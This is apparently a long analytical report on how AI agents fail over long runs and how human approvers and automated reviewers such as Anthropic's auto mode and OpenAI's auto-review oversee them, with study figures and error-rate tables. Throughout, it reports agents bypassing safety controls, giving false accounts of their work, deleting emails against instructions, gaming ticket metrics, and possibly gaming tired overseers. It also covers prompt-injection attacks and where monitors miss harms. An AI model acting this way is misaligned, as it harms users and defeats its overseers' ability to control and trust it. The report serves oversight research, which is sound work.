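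In the most common type of failure, at 15.4% of the total, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13.0% of failures it ignored instructions, in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of work, and in 10.3% it gave a false account of what it had done. Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of the total to 21%, while complaints about wasted resources and about agents stopping too late or too early increased. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models became better at following instructions, users gave them larger tasks.

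These percentages do not show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post when something dramatic or infuriating has happened. The posts also lean towards coding, because several of the largest and most active communities are devoted to it. In a check against human readers, the automated sorting found only about 66% of the failures the readers identified, though about 95% of those it flagged were real.

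To learn how often failures occur, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users and showed each of them scenarios for five types of failure. The types that most people had experienced differed from those that appeared most often on Reddit. Participants' memory was no better a guide to frequency. When asked at the start to recall a failure, only half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it.

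Participants expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. They gave the highest severity ratings to agents that bypassed a security control and agents that exposed private information. If they are right, a person who steps in only when something looks wrong will tend to miss the worst cases. But only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and many were imagining a failure they had never experienced. People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice, so some of the pattern may come from unfamiliarity.

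### Why long runs go astray

An early mistake can become the basis for later work. The agent's prompt includes its own earlier statements and results, so if it wrongly concludes at step 5 that a file is up to date, it may still be relying on that at step 500. One Reddit user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Any later work based on that file would have inherited the error. An agent can also keep following a plan that was sound at first but no longer fits the conditions. Mittal and colleagues compare this to what aviation researchers call plan continuation error, when a flight crew does the same.

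Instructions can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation to make room. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how a researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that condition, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut down the process. If the harness had withheld permission to delete, the agent could not have deleted the messages even after losing the instruction.

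An agent also runs into more obstacles on a long job. Three hours into a task, it may find that it can't access a file or that a security check blocks the next step. Asking for help would stop the work, and training may have rewarded the agent for persistence. In the Reddit posts, 4.2% of failures involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 1.3% involved bypassing or disabling a safety or security control. The second figure may be low because users often can't see when an agent bypasses or disables a control. Five of the 17 people who rated that failure in the survey had experienced it.

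Agents can pass part of their work to other agents, known as subagents. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions, so if it leaves out one of the user's restrictions, the subagent may never learn of it. Only 42 of the 6,623 reported failures involved unnecessary subagents or subagents with excessive permissions. There is little other evidence on how common or serious the problem is. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that none of the tasks in its original benchmark involved interaction with other autonomous agents.

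An open-ended task may also have no clear end point. The software tests in the earlier example either pass or fail, but an agent has no comparable way to tell when a market study is finished. It may stop too soon or go on indefinitely. One agent in the Reddit posts apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. An agent may also pursue a substitute measure instead of the real goal. One company judged its agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, then found that the agent was marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

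Expert judgement may be the only way to tell whether open-ended work is any good. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline on this kind of task, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. Similarly, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work by OpenAI's research agents can appear complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

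### Approved steps, unauthorised outcomes

An overseer can check every step an agent takes and still miss the steps' combined effect. Huang explains this by separating tasks, operations and outcomes. People authorise a task in ordinary language, such as "build a database". Systems permit operations, such as running a certain command or opening a certain file. Harm appears in the outcome, which may not have been approved by anyone. Huang points out that an approval record could list 47 permitted operations without showing what they would lead to.

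Suppose a shop asks an agent to make its website faster. The agent requests permission to copy the customer database for testing, then to move the copy to a faster server, and later to open that server to an outside testing service. Each request is reasonable for the job, but together they give outsiders access to customers' personal data, and the employee who approved the third request may not have known about the first. An overseer has to review the third request alongside the earlier ones to catch this, and check whether the shop ever agreed to share its customers' data.

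Huang's own cases only partly support the argument. In some of them, including the loss of company records at Replit and an outage at Amazon, a single destructive operation did much of the damage, so a better check on that step could have prevented it. Checking individual steps is still worthwhile and usually simpler than judging a whole run. The argument is more persuasive about harm that builds up gradually, which becomes more likely as runs get longer.

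Huang notes that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify whether the person should watch operations or outcomes. A Google DeepMind proposal goes further and would allow an agent to be given a task only if the outcome could be checked automatically. Each time work was handed on, the recipient would also get a statement of its authority, derived from the larger task the work came from. Huang infers that an instruction with no specified outcome grants a licence rather than defining a task, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible for what the agent does.

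DeepMind's rule would prevent some of the failures described in this section, but it would also exclude much of the work that people most want to delegate, including research and design. A company cannot specify the outcome of such work in advance, but it can usually name outcomes it would not accept, such as exposed customer data or an hour of website downtime, and have an overseer compare the run so far with that list.

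## How well do people supervise agents?

The simplest way to supervise an agent is to have a person approve each action before it runs. Anthropic tested how well people do this in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work with an agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

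The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those. Adding the testers as a second check behind the reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

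### How far the result carries over

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. The late group may include more testers who rushed, since they would have gotten through more requests. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

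The testers worked in an artificial setting with no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful, but they didn't know that the vendor was measuring how they handled approval requests. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did so well, and it published the result while announcing that the reviewer would become the default for many customers. The gap is too large for a modest bias to reverse, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often an engineer would catch a threat to her own production database. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

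People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. The first group blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, the second about 54%, and the third about 40%.

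Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Yan's participants faced 18 requests rather than dozens, read descriptions of each action instead of raw commands, and had no coding to do at the same time. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. Neither experiment separates these factors, but together the experiments suggest that people judge requests better when the requests are few, readable and often worth refusing. Even then, Yan's participants who decided case by case approved about 40% of the overreach.

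### What approval rates reveal

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive, because good supervision would also produce a high rate if nearly all requests were harmless. If 1% of an agent's requests deserve refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests, only one percentage point fewer than someone who approved everything without reading it. To tell the two overseers apart, an employer has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic's study ensured this by planting a bad request.

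Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But the gap doesn't measure attention precisely, because plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or may not be to the user's taste.

Many approval requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds that the most common kind of request shows a raw command on a single line. Less common kinds show more detail, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without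 asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect of the action clear. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

People will sensibly stop reading approval requests if careful reading rarely tells them anything useful, and their approvals are then a poor guide to what they want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tool that stops asking after repeated approvals may be responding only to the user's fatigue.

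### Older lessons from automation

Engineers knew about these problems long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as possible. That left operators to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it failed.

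Failures are rare, which makes them hard to watch for. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand, and a failure calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help,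 may require the greatest investment in training operators.

The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to agents, since their records are full of activity, but the loss of familiarity does seem to carry over. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code, because someone else had in effect written it. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They set limits and agreed on plans beforehand, then reviewed the results. To save effort, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

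Those shortcuts are close to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty advice. They made errors around 55% of the time, even when the information needed to catch the mistake was available. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect the first request of the day, so it may help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start.

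### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the more work people hand to agents, the less they practise the judgement and specialist skills that supervision requires. Newcomers may never acquire those skills. Experts may rely too heavily on an agent when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language.

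Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not show it happening in a deployed agent. Companies often judge agents by whether users approve of their work, and may use those approvals in training. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on these approvals could teach agents to produce more such plans, which would make careless approval even more likely. This would be reward hacking with the human overseer as the grader.

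Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lost skill is also indirect. Much of it comes from older automation, people's accounts of their own work, and studies of chatbots. One study, which they call initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It does not show that a year of supervising agents makes an engineer worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Showing that would require testing the same overseers repeatedly over many months, alongside similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

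Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to settle into good habits.

Usage data gives the objection some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to intervening when something needs correcting.

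That reading is plausible, but the number of interruptions does not show whether people stopped the right actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are clearly steering the work, which could improve the results even if these users are no better at spotting a rare dangerous command.

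### What an overseer has to know

A study of scientists shows how much expertise a proper check can require. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, so it passed.

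The researchers looked at how the agent had reached those numbers and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Someone who checked only the output would have approved a method that could give a badly wrong answer with other flies. Passi and Singh do not say how often agents make such mistakes, and a single laboratory could not establish that. Anyone checking this work needed access to the record and enough biology to know why each fly mattered.

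Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They argue that companies focus on intervention because a pause button or an approval request is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Simply showing people more information would not fix this. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents working together had to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

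The laboratory had a better check for another task, tracking the movement of flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their two lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions. A biologist could see at a glance whether the agent was still analysing a walking fly. But the graph would still look plausible if the agent's labels were off by a single video frame.

Samir Passi co-wrote this work, the paper with Mitchell, and the developer interviews, so the three are not fully independent confirmations. The studies by Anthropic and Yan used other methods and also found that people approved many actions they should have stopped.

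### An attention budget

Even a perfectly alert expert would run out of time. Suppose an agent makes two tool calls a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one, recall the task and decide. That person can review 120 actions an hour, exactly as many as one agent produces. With 20 agents, the share of actions the person can review is:

120 ÷ (20 × 120) = 5%

To review every request, the person would have to make a decision every 1.5 seconds. Even at the slower pace of 120 an hour, they would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 requests.

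*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that asks a person to review five actions with one that asks for three hundred approvals. By the three-hundredth, the person is clicking from habit and may let a harmful action through, so the system with more human review produces the worse outcome. The comparison is an illustration, not an experiment, but the decline that Anthropic measured is consistent with it.

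The workload is more manageable if people review only actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls made through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 20 agents would take about 19 irreversible actions an hour. One person could review each for two minutes in about 38 minutes, provided that something else identified those actions accurately.

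| What the person reviews | Actions an hour | Time for each | Total time per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,400 | 30 seconds | 20 hours |
| Irreversible actions only | 19 | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, plus 0.1% of the others by mistake | 22 | 2 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, plus 1% of the others by mistake | 43 | 2 minutes | 86 minutes |

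Even a 1% false alarm rate more than doubles the work here, which then exceeds the time available. If the system selects too few actions, the person never sees the ones it missed. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic had a Claude model classify the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. Agents that handle payments or correspondence would probably take irreversible actions more often, though a company could approve some routine ones in advance.

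### What people still do best

Anthropic's study tested only whether people notice a dangerous command among routine requests while doing other work. The automatic reviewer was far better at this than the testers, so companies have good reason to give that job to a machine. The study doesn't show that human oversight is worthless, because other parts of supervision depend on knowledge or authority that the machine lacks.

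People decide what an agent is for and what it may do. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed listed things the agent must never delete, and many split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Such limits work only if they don't leave the decision for later. Yan's rule writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them when asked. A "never" rule would have stopped those actions without anyone having to review them.

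People also know what they meant to authorise. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer had allowed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. As in the full-disk example, the reviewer had to infer what the request covered, when the user could have clarified it in seconds. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice assumes they review carefully, and Anthropic's study did not measure how often careful reviewers succeed.

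People reviewing the rare cases that are escalated to them should be able to do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand back control so the person can change its details and add context. With the second option, a finance manager could correct the amount of a payment instead of rejecting it and waiting for the agent to try again. Salerno and colleagues suggest that people should also be able to say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach, since an agent whose action is simply rejected may try the same thing another way.

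Reviewing finished work suits people too, because they can choose what to examine and take their time. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because his coworkers would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Reading every line takes a lot of work, so it makes sense only where a mistake would matter.

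People need protected time to oversee agents. Passi and Singh want organisations to treat oversight as part of the job, with its own hours and staff, instead of adding it to a full workload. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long runs. They also recommend removing productivity targets that penalise careful review, and keeping the overseer's role separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

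Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who has the authority to halt an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its record, demand that it repeat the work, or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. An employee who approves an agent's work without those powers can be blamed for failures that the developer or the employer made likely.

Expertise fades without practice, so Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also propose asking overseers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's output, and planting known errors to check whether overseers still catch them. Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, so a company that adopts them should measure whether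 they help. Planted errors can measure this directly, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

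## How does a second agent approve or block actions before they run?

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review both let a second AI model take over approving a coding agent's actions. Auto mode selects actions for review mainly by type, while auto-review reviews an agent's requests to leave its sandbox or use a tool that needs approval.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In one incident inside Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The company tuned auto mode to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, but auto mode also blocks harmful actions that result from planted instructions.

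Checking begins with what the agent reads. When a web page, file or command result comes back, a detector scans it for text that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. If the detector finds any, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

When the agent requests a tool call, Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Users and administrators can allow or forbid particular actions in advance. The agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse such edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder generally go to the reviewer.

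The reviewer starts with a fast filter. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so auto mode seldom runs the slower second stage.

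To make that judgement, the model compares the action with a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, even a user's explicit permission has to be specific. For example, a user who allows the agent to "force-push", which means overwriting a project's shared history, must also name the branch.

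Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer enforces these, but it finds them by rereading the conversation, so a limit can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

After a refusal, the agent learns the reason, or at least which rule it broke, and looks for a safer approach. If the reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If an unattended run reaches either limit and has nobody to ask, Claude Code now just blocks the action and lets the agent continue. In March 2026, it ended the run instead.

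### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can edit files in the user's working folder and read most other files on the computer, but it has no network access. It has to submit a request only when it needs to go beyond these limits, for instance to download a software package.

In manual mode, Codex then waits for the user. With auto-review, it sends the request to a second Codex agent that decides whether the action should run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the exact request and a condensed record of the run, which includes some tool results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks for missing facts, but rarely does. It returns a decision and its reasons.

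If the reviewer refuses, Codex passes the reasons to the agent and tells it not to seek the same result by other means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal and let the agent retry that exact action once. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if company policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

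OpenAI separates doing the task from approving actions because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions inside the company. The agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have stopped the work 720 times instead of 3, which fits OpenAI's estimate that auto-review causes roughly 200 times fewer stops.

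The reviewer never saw the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. An agent can still do harm there, for example by ruining files it is allowed to edit or changing code that the user later runs with full access.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI published its own for auto-review in April.

| Reviewer | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
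| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

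Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI relied on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test.

OpenAI's 0.9% may overstate the reviewer's false alarm rate, because people often approve requests without much thought and some of the refusals may have been right. The figure also covers only requests for approval, and refusals made up 0.07% of all actions in OpenAI's deployment.

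The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injections covers attacks that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They add that the reviewer mostly let these through because it judged the harm too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment.

Both systems limit repeated refusals, and Anthropic's error rates help explain why. If a reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three harmful attempts, it would miss at least one 43% of the time. Three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so harmless work would almost never reach the limit by chance. Real errors do cluster, though, and Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

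Later tests suggest auto mode has improved. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Apollo Research had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against some of them, the reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

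Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. It provides better evidence for OpenAI's safeguards, because 19.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no auto-review.

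The comparison between the companies may not hold in ordinary use. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older Claude model and a browser connection without either company's built-in protections. OpenAI has since updated auto-review. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the results for auto mode but wanted more independent confirmation.

### 83 catches and 4,000 false alarms

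If agents took a million actions and 100 were harmful, a reviewer with auto mode's March error rates would block 83 of the harmful actions and miss 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only about 2% of the actions it blocked would be harmful.

Statisticians call the share of refusals that are correct the reviewer's precision. Its recall is the share of harmful actions it catches, here 83%. If *h* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

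precision = *h*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

Precision falls as harmful actions become rarer, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | about 4,000 | 68% |

If a person spent two minutes reviewing each refusal in the example, getting the 83 catches would take about 136 hours. Auto mode and auto-review avoid most of this work by returning refusals to the agent, which loses a little time and tries another approach. But people still see some refusals, and if nearly all of those are mistaken, they may start to overrule them by habit.

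These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows how many actions in a million are harmful. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that somebody noticed. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same harms that people do, its true miss rate is higher. Anthropic's employees may also use agents differently from other customers, which could change both error rates.

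How far a user can trust an approval also depends on the share of incoming work that is bad. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses the share of incoming code changes that are wrong to calculate what share of the accepted changes are correct. It sets the incoming share at 16.7%, based on changes to the web framework Django that had passed their tests but failed a further check. If the reviewer had auto mode's March error rates, about 3% of the changes it accepted would be wrong. In the million-action example, only 17 of nearly 996,000 approved actions would be harmful.

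### Catching more or interrupting less

Auto mode's fast filter misses fewer harmful actions than the full reviewer, but it blocks far more harmless ones. By itself, the filter missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the million-action example, adding the slower judgement would miss about 10 more harmful actions but raise about 81,000 fewer false alarms. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for routine coding, but not if one of those 10 actions would destroy a customer database.

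OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it built an agent to review code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the company accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the agent to report a problem only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost:

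chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The reviewer should report the bug only if it is more than one-third sure that the bug is real. If the bug would take 100 hours to fix, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with only 2% precision can be worth having if the harm it prevents is serious enough.

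Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Many of the other comments may have been wrong or not worth acting on, and the figure does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also uses automated checks to score a model's code during training. There, it accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible, because those false alarms don't waste a developer's time.

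An action reviewer should favor recall more than a code reviewer should, at least when an action can't be undone, because later testing may catch a missed bug but nobody can take back a sent email. But a mistaken refusal is also more disruptive than a mistaken code comment, because it stops the agent, whereas a developer can ignore the comment.

Anthropic's Claude Code team also tries to minimize the time people spend reviewing code without increasing incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo), according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Several agents look for bugs and others vote on the findings, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, and developers see a finding only if enough agents agree. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. The team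 also relied on several other checks, so voting may not explain the improvement. But tracking reverts is a sensible way to check whether showing developers fewer comments leads to more repairs later.

### When the command does not reveal the harm

A reviewer that lacks the relevant facts will either approve some harmful actions or block some safe ones. For example, a command to clean up and rebuild a project might delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on the contents of a file that the command refers to.

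*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer on 102 tasks in which the user asks an agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin in which the tool is harmless. When the reviewer saw the whole conversation but not what the tool did, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers then ran each command in a sealed container before the review, showed the reviewer what had changed, and undid the changes if it refused. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

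Auto mode did much worse on this test. With it, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no reviewer, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results do not directly measure Anthropic's product. The agent without a reviewer also used a different harness, which may explain some of the difference.

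For a fairer comparison, they replaced Anthropic's reviewer in Claude Code with their own, keeping the same models. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set. The improvement on hidden harm is very large, but they were testing their own invention, so others should repeat the experiment. Restoring the container can't undo anything that has left it, so the method suits file changes better than emails or payments.

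*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, and reports an overall miss rate of 81.0% across 253 actions that changed something. That rate applies to unusually difficult cases, not typical use. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer because auto mode treated them as routine file edits. A more accurate reviewer would not have caught those actions.

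### Delay and computing costs

Every review makes the agent wait. The median review in Wu and colleagues' system took 3.2 seconds. At that pace, reviewing every step of a 1,000-step run would add about 53 minutes. Reviewing only 72 steps, the 7.2% share in OpenAI's example, would add less than four minutes. A person who took 30 seconds to review each of those 72 steps would need 36 minutes, and the agent would also have to wait whenever that person was busy.

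Wu and colleagues' system cost about two cents per task in computing. A stronger model or a longer record to read can raise the cost. Anthropic counts auto mode's reviews towards the usage of many business customers, though it stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them in August. Auto mode keeps the extra cost down by reusing most of the fast filter's computation in its slower judgement.

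If companies get too many reviews of mundane actions, OpenAI advises them to adjust the sandbox to cover their common safe work. It warns against very broad exceptions, which can remove the protection auto-review is supposed to provide.

More computing can also make a reviewer more precise. When Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computing OpenAI's code reviewer could use, it found many of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed even with a small amount. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. But the test could not count new bugs as successes, so it may understate the benefit of extra computing.

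### Is a fallible reviewer better than the person it replaces?

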